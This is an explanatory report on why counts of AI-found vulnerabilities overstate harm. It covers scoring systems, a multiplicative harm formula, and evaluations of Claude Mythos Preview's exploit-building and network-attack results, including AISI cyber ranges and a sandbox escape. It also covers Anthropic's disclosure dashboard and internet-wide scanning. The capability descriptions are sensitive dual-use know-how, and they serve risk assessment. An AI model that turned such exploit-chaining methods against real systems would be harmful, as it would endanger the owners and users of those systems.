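# Estimating the harm from AI vulnerability discovery with data on exposed systems, configurations and patching

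## Why a count of vulnerabilities is not an estimate of harm

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the system's owner did not permit, such as read private files or run their own code on the machine. AI models now find these mistakes in large numbers, and governments, AI developers and the people who run computer systems want to know how much damage will follow. People often use the number of discoveries as an estimate of the damage because it is the easiest figure to obtain.

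A count of vulnerabilities is a poor estimate of the harm they cause. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November. But growth in discoveries has not brought equal growth in known exploitation. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 45% more published vulnerabilities in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. That gap may partly close, because attackers often start using a vulnerability months or years after its publication. Even without that delay, a gap would be likely, because a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker chooses it, the software is running somewhere the attacker can reach, with the relevant settings and without the fix, and the attack works.

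### Findings, exploits and patches

A model produces a *finding*, a possible vulnerability that no person has checked. It becomes a *confirmed vulnerability* once a human reviewer or the software's maintainer judges it to be a real security flaw. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Researchers often send the maintainer a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the problem. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishing such code can make an attack more likely but does not show that one has happened or will happen.

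Maintainers fix a flaw with a *patch*, a corrected version of the software. The released fix, called an *upstream patch*, protects users only once they install it, which they may do the same day, a year later or never. Anthropic describes a convention in which researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes first, so that users have time to update.

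A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, and an *n-day* is a publicly known one whose patch many systems have not installed. Releasing a patch turns a zero-day into an n-day and gives attackers a hint, since they can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainer changed. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that researchers at Google suspect most of the recent growth in exploitation comes from n-days, possibly because language models speed up this comparison. So even when a well-meaning defender finds a vulnerability, a period of danger begins when the patch is released.

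### What CVE, CVSS, EPSS and KEV record

Four public records describe vulnerabilities after disclosure, and each answers a different question.

A **CVE** is an identifier for a software flaw. An authorised body, often the software's own vendor, assigns the number and publishes a description with at least one public reference. The record lets people be sure they are talking about the same flaw, but it establishes little else. Many flaws never receive a CVE, because some maintainers ship a fix without an advisory and cloud providers often repair their own services without requesting a number.

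**CVSS** is a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 upwards as critical. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the arithmetic. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

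Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The weights in the first line stand for how the attacker reaches the flaw (attack vector), how special the conditions must be (attack complexity), what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to help. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw scores 9.8 if an anonymous attacker can use it over a network to take full control, under ordinary conditions and without a user's help. The number of machines running the software does not affect this score.

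CVSS has optional "environmental" metrics for an organisation's own circumstances, but the US National Vulnerability Database fills in only the base metrics, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." If a maintainer withholds the details of a flaw and nobody else has published anything useful about it, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10.0.

**EPSS** estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes an earlier version, which was trained on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts and whose inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age and the availability of exploit code. EPSS does not account for an organisation's own defences, and it does not estimate the impact of an attack, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

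**KEV** stands for known exploited vulnerability. To enter CISA's catalogue, a flaw needs a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild. CISA does not consider how exploitable the flaw looks. Neither scanning for the flaw nor a proof of concept counts as exploitation, but a failed attempt does, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. A listing therefore shows that somebody tried to exploit the flaw, but it does not give the number of victims, which in principle could be zero. VulnCheck, the firm where Garrity works, keeps its own catalogue based on the same general idea.

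Records of severity, predicted exploitation and actual exploitation agree poorly. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis by Tan and colleagues of roughly 132,000 vulnerabilities with CVSS scores, which found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. They also cite a comparison of 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities by Koscinski and colleagues, in which only 19.9% of the flaws that attackers later exploited had ever exceeded an EPSS score of 0.5, and more than 22% had no score before the exploitation. A low score for an exploited flaw doesn't by itself show that the estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen. A missing score is worse because it leaves defenders with no estimate when they could use one.

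It helps to distinguish four ideas. *Severity* is how bad the technical consequences of a flaw can be; the CVSS score combines this with some measure of how easy the flaw is to exploit. *Exploitability* is how easily an attacker can use the flaw. *Exposure* is how many systems with the flaw an attacker can reach. *Harm* is what the victims lose. US policy has moved towards this separation. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive requiring federal agencies to rank their patching by risk. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions agencies now ask: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. This is a sensible way for one agency to order its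 work, but it doesn't produce a total across organisations or an estimate in dollars.

### What a capability evaluation contributes to a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and the steps they could take to get it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that a threat model specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, and state its assumptions about the skills and tools the attacker needs. A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do, in this case find vulnerabilities or build exploits. It provides evidence about some of the steps in a threat model, mainly those where a shortage of human skill used to hold attackers back.

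Developers nonetheless tend to base their safety thresholds on capabilities. Amazon's threshold, for example, concerns whether a model would help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better proxy for it than the computing power used in training, but it lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capabilities are only the source of risk. Their method multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

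### The harm formula

The same kind of multiplication works starting from the flaw instead of the attacker, which makes room for data on the systems that have it:

**H = q × N × c × u × a × L**

H is the expected loss from one vulnerability over a stated period, such as a year. The factors are:

- **q**, the probability that attackers use the flaw at all in that period;
- **N**, the number of exposed systems running the software, meaning systems that an attacker can reach over the public internet;
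- **c**, the share of those in a vulnerable configuration, with the settings, modules or mode of use that the flaw requires;
- **u**, the share of the vulnerable systems still unpatched when the attack comes;
- **a**, the share of the unpatched systems that attackers actually compromise;
- **L**, the average loss per compromised system.

For a zero-day, u is 1 because there is no patch to install. For an n-day, u starts near 1 and falls as users update, so it depends on when the attack arrives and how fast people patch.

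The stated period also matters for q. An EPSS score covers 30 days, and Hellsten and colleagues extend it to a year with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), where p is the 30-day score. A score of 1% becomes about 11.5%. They call the assumption of a constant score naive, because in practice the score changes daily.

In a typical capability evaluation, the model receives a copy of some software, or a test machine with it installed, and the evaluators record whether the model finds the flaw or produces a working exploit. This setup in effect sets N, c and u to 1, and there is no owner with anything to lose. A good result is still informative. If exploits become easier to produce, attackers will probably use more flaws, which raises q, and an exploit that works reliably raises a. An exploit that takes hours instead of weeks to develop also catches more systems before their owners have patched,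 so the result bears on the timing behind u, though not on the owners' habits. But the result contains almost no information about how many hospitals run the software, how many of them switched on the affected module, or what a day of downtime costs them.

"Almost" is needed because a model that could carry an attack through to data theft and a ransom demand might raise L or make small victims worth attacking. But evaluators would need a different test to detect that ability, and loss data to estimate the added losses.

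H also includes harm that would have occurred without AI. The harm due to AI is H with the model available minus H without it. This is why Murray and colleagues estimate a baseline before they estimate *uplift*, the increase in attackers' success, volume or reach that comes from using AI. The difference can be negative if a defender's model finds the flaw first and users install the patch before attackers exploit it.

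### Two equally severe flaws

Suppose two vulnerabilities both have a CVSS score of 9.8. One is in a remote-access gateway that many companies use, and the other is in an optional module of a small media server. An AI model builds a working exploit for each with equal ease, so q and a are the same for both.

| Factor | Gateway | Media server |
|---|---|---|
| q, probability of use in attacks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
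| N, exposed systems | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| c, share in a vulnerable configuration | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| u, share unpatched when the attack comes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a, share of those compromised | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L, average loss per compromise | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| **H, expected loss** | **$100 million** | **$100,000** |

If attacks come, the gateway flaw leads to 4,000 compromised systems and the media-server flaw to 20. After accounting for the even chance that attacks never come and for the difference in losses, the expected harm from the gateway flaw is a thousand times greater, although no single factor in the estimate differs by more than ten times. Both flaws would look identical in the evaluation, and each would add one to a count of findings.

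### Where the formula can mislead

None of the six factors is known precisely, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If the plausible range for each runs from a third of the best guess to three times it, and the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the range for H runs from about a fifteenth of the best guess to fifteen times it (a factor of 3 to the power √6). If all six factors are off by threefold in the same direction, H is off by a factor of 3 to the power 6, or 729. Murray and colleagues give each factor in their model a range, draw values from the ranges many times and report the spread of results. This represents the uncertainty better than a single figure, but the spread is only as reliable as the ranges.

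The factors also depend on one another. Attackers prefer widely used software, so q tends to rise with N. News of an attack makes people patch, so a high q can lower u. The formula remains valid if analysts measure each share among the systems left after the previous step, and L among the systems that attackers compromise, but the available figures usually come from different populations. For example, half the exposed systems might belong to small firms, which leave 80% unpatched and lose $10,000 per compromise, and half to large firms, which leave 20% unpatched and lose $90,000. If every attack on an unpatched system succeeds, multiplying the plain averages (50% and $50,000) gives $25,000 per system, but the true figure is $13,000 because most of the victims are small firms.

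N counts only systems facing the internet, and this omission seems the hardest to repair. Attackers who have entered one machine move on to others behind it, and some flaws are useful only at that stage. The published records from Anthropic's programme include several such flaws in the Linux kernel, which let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. An attacker needs access to the machine before using one, so an internet scan cannot measure how many systems are at risk, and setting N to zero would wrongly put the harm at zero. An analyst can include some of this harm in L by counting the damage to the whole organisation when its gateway is compromised. Even that may be too crude for industrial networks. Hellsten and colleagues, working from a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network attacked in 2015, observe that the impact of an attack often depends more on movement through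 the machines that connect parts of such a network than on the severity of any single vulnerability.

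## What AI vulnerability tests measure and how many findings hold up

Two kinds of public evidence help show how much AI models add to the danger from software flaws. AI developers and government institutes test what models can do under controlled conditions, and a few organisations publish what happened after people checked the models' findings. Both kinds of evidence are most complete for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic at first shared it only with selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. This programme, called Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners. SC Media, a trade publication, put the number of organisations with access at about 200 by June.

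### How the discovery test worked

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other machines. They essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it gave up or produced a report with a proof of concept.

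The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file so that they would not all report the same bug. They chose where to start by having the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants would score 1, and one that processes data from the internet would score 5. Another copy of the model then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting. That step removed bugs that would affect almost nobody, but it relied on the model's judgement rather than data about how people deploy the software.

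Most of the flaws were memory-safety errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects these errors as the program runs, so the test can distinguish real errors from false reports almost perfectly. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an older model, Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

The crash detector shows only that the error occurs. An attacker may be unable to reach the faulty code on a normally configured system, or may gain nothing by reaching it. The detector also misses logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because nothing crashes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect check for logic errors, so the accuracy they report for memory errors may not apply to them.

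Mythos Preview's testers had it look for unknown flaws partly because it scored close to the maximum on existing benchmarks, and partly because a model's training data may include descriptions of published flaws. In a few tests on known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview did refer to published walkthroughs. Because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, tests on unknown flaws cannot measure what share the model missed.

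The test gives a useful figure for cost. Searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A threat model should therefore use the cost of the whole search, or a few hundred dollars per finding.

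### From flaws to exploits

Many of the findings did not lead to exploits. The model found a 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. It found a memory error in a program that runs virtual machines, but could not build a working exploit. It also found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. But when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it combined two to four kernel flaws into a working exploit in nearly a dozen cases.

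These successes concerned Anthropic more than the discoveries. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that, in internal testing, they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into complete attacks.

The best-known result comes from a test of how well models can exploit flaws that have already been found. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Carlini and colleagues asked each model to turn these flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partially succeeded in 29 more attempts.

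The 181 figure counts successful attempts, not distinct vulnerabilities. *Firefox 147*, a summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests), reports five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires running code beyond what JavaScript alone permits.

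The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which confines code from a web page even after that code has taken over the process it runs in. An attacker would normally need a further flaw to escape the sandbox in a real copy of Firefox, so 72.4% is not the success rate against the browsers that people use. However, Carlini and colleagues report that they and the model built an attack that also escaped the sandbox of one browser, starting from an exploit that the model had written alone.

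A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a collection for automated bug-hunting. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a full control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the bottom two tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the bottom two tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets. Ten is a small number for 7,000 runs, but attackers can repeat the search and may need only one flaw in software their victims use.

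### Tests on simulated networks

Finding and exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whether models can break into a whole network. It uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which experts arrange machines and weaknesses so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

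According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles that each test one skill, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, whereas no model could solve any before April 2025.

Results on the ranges have improved since. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also reports that this version completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. That range focuses on industrial equipment, and no model had solved it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had completed it in 8 of 10, according to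 Onyx Digital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which cites AISI's findings in the Opus 5 system card.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank these models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds in 6. The change from no completions to several is better supported than any difference among the models that succeed.

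The newer system cards also suggest that cyber skills do not all advance together. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of its contemporary Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In July, it reported that Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Yet AISI found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on "The Last Ones", probably because the range contains ready-made weaknesses, so success depends more on planning and persistence than on writing difficult exploits. An analyst who uses a single "cyber capability" score in a threat model would miss this difference and might adjust the wrong step of the model.

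Public evidence about later models is less specific. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 161.98 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 159.46 for Mythos 5, with overlapping margins of error. The index measures general ability, so it is at best weak evidence of hacking ability.

Some of these tests probably understate what models can do. AISI limits each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI's narrower tasks have a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, but Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of those six would take an expert more than eight hours. Tasks that a model always solves cannot show how much more it can do. Epoch AI, a research institute, says early comparisons of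 GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had the same problem. Scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the leading models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates depend on few models and few long tasks, and AISI does not treat them as forecasts. Still, a test result that is only six months old probably comes from a weaker model than attackers will soon have.

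### What the tests leave out

In other respects, the tests are much easier than a real attack. AISI's ranges are small, and the model starts with access to the network, so its score does not reflect the difficulty of getting in. The ranges have no defenders watching and no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the results do not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

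The main discovery test supplies source code, which outsiders lack for most commercial products. Carlini and colleagues also had the model reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and search it for flaws. They report that it found some in closed-source browsers and operating systems, so the test's reliance on source code matters less than it seems.

Test scores also give little information about who can use the capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A score for the model without safeguards therefore overstates what a criminal can do through the public version, as long as the safeguards work. Safeguards matter for less specialised models too. When Anthropic turned them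 off on its public models, those models could also build exploits for flaws that already had patches, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

As with other capability evaluations, the number of systems and users at risk has to come from other data.

These omissions carry over into the safety thresholds that AI developers base on capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of these thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have only weak links to empirical evidence. Meta's thresholds have this problem even though Meta defines them by outcomes. One concerns the automated takeover of a fully patched company network that follows best security practice. Meta associates this outcome with the ability to solve complex hacking puzzles at a professional level. Mythos Preview already does well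 at AISI's expert-level puzzles, but this does not establish that it could take over such a network, as AISI's caution about well-defended systems implies.

### What happened to 37,966 findings

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own code in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. Outsiders cannot check most of these results because the partners have not published the details.

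Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow. Anthropic publishes a dashboard with the number of findings at each stage, covering Mythos Preview and its other models. These are the counts for 2 November 2026:

| Dashboard entry | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checks |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have examined |
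| Valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings that maintainers received after a firm's check |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent without an outside check |
| Total reported | 5,087 | The sum of the two reporting routes |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers have responded |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

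Most findings drop out between stages because nobody has got to them yet. The six firms that Anthropic pays to check findings have examined 17% of the candidates and rejected only 367. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the pace. Dividing 629 by 37,966 gives 1.7%, but that would be the share of findings that hold up only if each stage tested everything that passed the one before and rejected the rest.

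The 5,087 reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 valid ones. Almost two thirds of them went straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. These direct reports may include false positives. Fewer than a third of the findings the firms judged valid have reached maintainers through the firms. Some of the rest are duplicates, and many more are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

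The share that the firms judged valid, 94.2%, is the most useful figure for estimating how many findings are real, but it does not come from a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look high or critical in severity. In May, Mythos Preview had rated only 27% of the candidates that severe, so the accuracy of the rest is much less certain. If the unreviewed candidates were as accurate as the reviewed ones, about 35,800 of the total would be valid. If all the unreviewed candidates were wrong, the figure would be 6,009. The truth is probably much closer to the upper figure, since nothing suggests that accuracy drops sharply outside the reviewed group, but that figure is an extrapolation and analysts should label it as one.

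The backlog of unreported candidates is growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by about 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500. At that rate of reporting, the candidates now waiting would take more than four years to report. In June, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers in roughly 60 days, and that reporting the whole set at that pace would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic will not need to report every candidate, because some will turn out to be wrong or trivial and other people will find and fix some first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 18 published cases where the patch came before Anthropic's report.

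The small number of patches also reflects limited labour more than false findings. Anthropic said high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. It also said it probably undercounts patches, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. Businesses that used another Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses not having to go through volunteers and a disclosure process.

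Maintainers have had reason to be wary of AI-generated bug reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects knew these reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Mozilla found that their quality then improved suddenly. However, a plausible but wrong report still takes almost no effort to generate and a lot of time to disprove, and the time maintainers spend on it delays real patches.

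### What "valid" includes

The dashboard's count of valid findings includes real bugs that other people had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic says it relies on the outside firms for this figure and learns the maintainer's view only later. It calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

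Duplicates inflate a harm estimate by counting one flaw twice, while flaws in unreachable code add little or nothing to the harm. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals, including the number of reports, fell between October and November, mainly because Anthropic corrected for many reported findings that were duplicates of its other findings.

Garrity doubts the accuracy figure, which stood at 91.4% when he wrote in September. He notes that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings then contained 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an entry counts as withdrawn if Anthropic retracts the finding, but also if the issue was already known or if an edit to the details created a new entry. Garrity also objects that the dashboard gave 421 patched findings when the ledger had 202. That objection is harder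 to answer, and outsiders cannot fully check the programme's results until such totals agree.

He also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Mythos produced five findings in curl. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability.

The curl case is good evidence that accuracy can be poor on a particular project, but it doesn't show that most of the 37,966 findings are wrong. If 5.8% of findings are false, as the dashboard implies, fewer than one in 500 groups of five should contain three or more false positives. Curl may be unusual, perhaps because people have already searched it so thoroughly, or a maintainer may apply a stricter standard than an outside firm. But Anthropic has reported findings to 680 projects, so one result this bad could occur by chance, and people are more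 likely to write about a surprising result than an ordinary one.

### How severe the findings are

Claude, the firms and the maintainers can each rate a finding's severity, and their ratings differ. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating for 89% of the 198 findings they reviewed. Later results showed less agreement. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so they rated about three in ten of the valid findings as less serious than the model had.

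In September, Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' own. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The maintainers' ratings are probably more accurate, since they know how people use the software and whether attackers can reach the affected part. But they may have an incentive to play down flaws in their own work. They also usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so the comparison leaves out most findings. Garrity suspects that a generic prompt produced Claude's ratings and that a severity expert could write a better one. He can't test this, because Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS metrics behind the ratings.

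By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source findings as high or critical, and Anthropic projected from its reviewers' results that nearly 3,900 of them would be confirmed at that severity. Reducing the 90.6% of reviewed findings that were valid by the ratio between the maintainers' ratings and Claude's gives a lower projection of about 3,150. Both projections assume that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. If they do, the model overcounted serious flaws by a factor of about two. That error is modest compared with differences in usage, since one piece of software can have ten or a hundred times as many users as another.

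## Counting exposed systems with internet-wide scans

Most public figures for N, the number of exposed systems in the harm formula, come from internet-wide scans. A scanner sends a short message to every address on the public internet and records which ones respond and how. Scans reach most internet-facing systems, at least on commonly used ports. Their largest errors come from misidentifying systems or misjudging whether they have a particular flaw, which can change a count by a factor of ten or more.

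### From an address to a count

The scanner first looks for addresses that respond. IPv4, the older internet address format, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Each address has 65,536 ports, which are numbered channels that let one machine offer several services. ZMap, an open-source tool from 2013, can scan all IPv4 addresses on one port from a single computer. It sends a packet to each address in pseudorandom order, which spreads the load across networks. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool now accounts for over a third of all internet-wide scan traffic. Researchers, security companies and attackers all use it.

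A response shows only that something at the address accepts connections. Firewalls and similar devices often accept connections for services that don't exist, so the scanner makes a second, fuller connection to identify the service. It can't rely on the port number, because only 3% of services that use HTTP, the protocol of the web, run on port 80, the port officially assigned to it.

The scanner then identifies the product and version that is running. Many services send a *banner*, a line of text with the software's name and version, to anyone who connects. Others can be identified by the title of a login page or the format of an error message. Finally, the scanner compares the version with those that each CVE affects, or sends a request that tests for the flaw directly. The total usually counts *endpoints*, which are combinations of an address and a port, and one machine can have several.

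Few analysts run these scans themselves, because companies sell access to the results. Shodan, which launched in 2009, is the best known. Censys began as a research project at the University of Michigan and now tracks 794 million services on IPv4 addresses. The paper *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Censys scans about 200 of the most useful ports every day from sites in North America, Europe and Asia, and works through all the others over nine months. It compares what it finds with about 10,000 fingerprints of known products, and removes services that have not responded for 72 hours.

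To measure how much Censys misses, its staff scanned a random 0.1% of all address and port combinations and looked up the results in their database. They estimate that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten most popular ports and 97% on the top hundred, but only 62% across all ports. Missed systems are therefore a minor source of error when counting a product that normally uses a standard web port, but a larger one for industrial equipment, which often runs on unusual ports.

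### Version labels and test requests

The easier way to tell whether a system has a flaw is to check its version label. If the banner gives version 2.3 and the advisory lists version 2.3 as affected, the scanner flags the system. This needs no new scan, so a count can appear on the day of the advisory. A more direct way is to send a test request, a harmless message to which a vulnerable system responds differently from a repaired one.

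Test requests are scarce because someone has to write each one and make sure it does no damage. Censys staff call this work highly manual and sometimes impossible. One of their ordinary probes, which followed the protocol, triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, and they had to stop scanning until the owners had patched. In 2024 Shodan used test requests for 38 CVEs and version information for 8,199. An analyst will probably have only version information for a flaw that an AI model has just found.

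Some publishers explain which kind of evidence they used. Shadowserver, a nonprofit organisation, warns network operators about vulnerable web services in its *CRITICAL* report, which describes the check used for each flaw. For the email software Zimbra, Shadowserver relies entirely on the software's build date and warns of false positives. For one flaw in Palo Alto Networks' remote-access product, it adds "possible" to the label because it can't tell whether the owner has applied a workaround. For two flaws in a similar product from Ivanti, it uses a test request.

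Other counts don't measure vulnerability. On 31 March 2026, Shadowserver (2026) saw over 17,100 addresses running an access product from F5 that attackers were exploiting, and described the figure as "just a population assessment". It gave a similar warning a few days later when it counted about 2,000 servers running Fortinet's FortiClient EMS. Readers can easily miss such warnings. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* includes one article with a headline about 14,000 F5 systems that "remain exposed" as attackers exploit the flaw, and another that does note that nobody knew how many of the Fortinet servers already had the patch.

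These counts correspond to different parts of the harm formula. A population count estimates N. A count by version label estimates N × u, the exposed systems without the fix. A count by test request comes closer to N × c × u, because the test normally succeeds only on systems with the settings the flaw requires. Multiplying a test-based count by c, the share of systems in a vulnerable configuration, would therefore apply the configuration adjustment twice.

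### How often the scanners are wrong

In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) checked the detections of Shodan and two smaller services, ONYPHE and LeakIX. They started with 104,930 endpoints that Shodan had recently flagged for at least one of 37 CVEs. Between 28 July and 17 August 2024, they tested every endpoint for all 37 flaws in five rounds and discarded endpoints whose results changed between rounds. They ran the tests with Nuclei, an open-source tool with test requests written by volunteers. They confirmed that 23 of the 37 tests worked by running them on copies of the vulnerable software. They couldn't do this for the other 14, mostly because software such as Microsoft Exchange is hard to set up for this.

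For 18 of the 21 CVEs with version-based detections in Shodan, Nuclei contradicted more than 95% of those detections. Shodan's own test requests were more reliable. Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of their detections for 11 of 17 CVEs, but for 10 of the 17 it found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan had. Counts based on version labels therefore seem far too high, while counts based on Shodan's test requests are too low.

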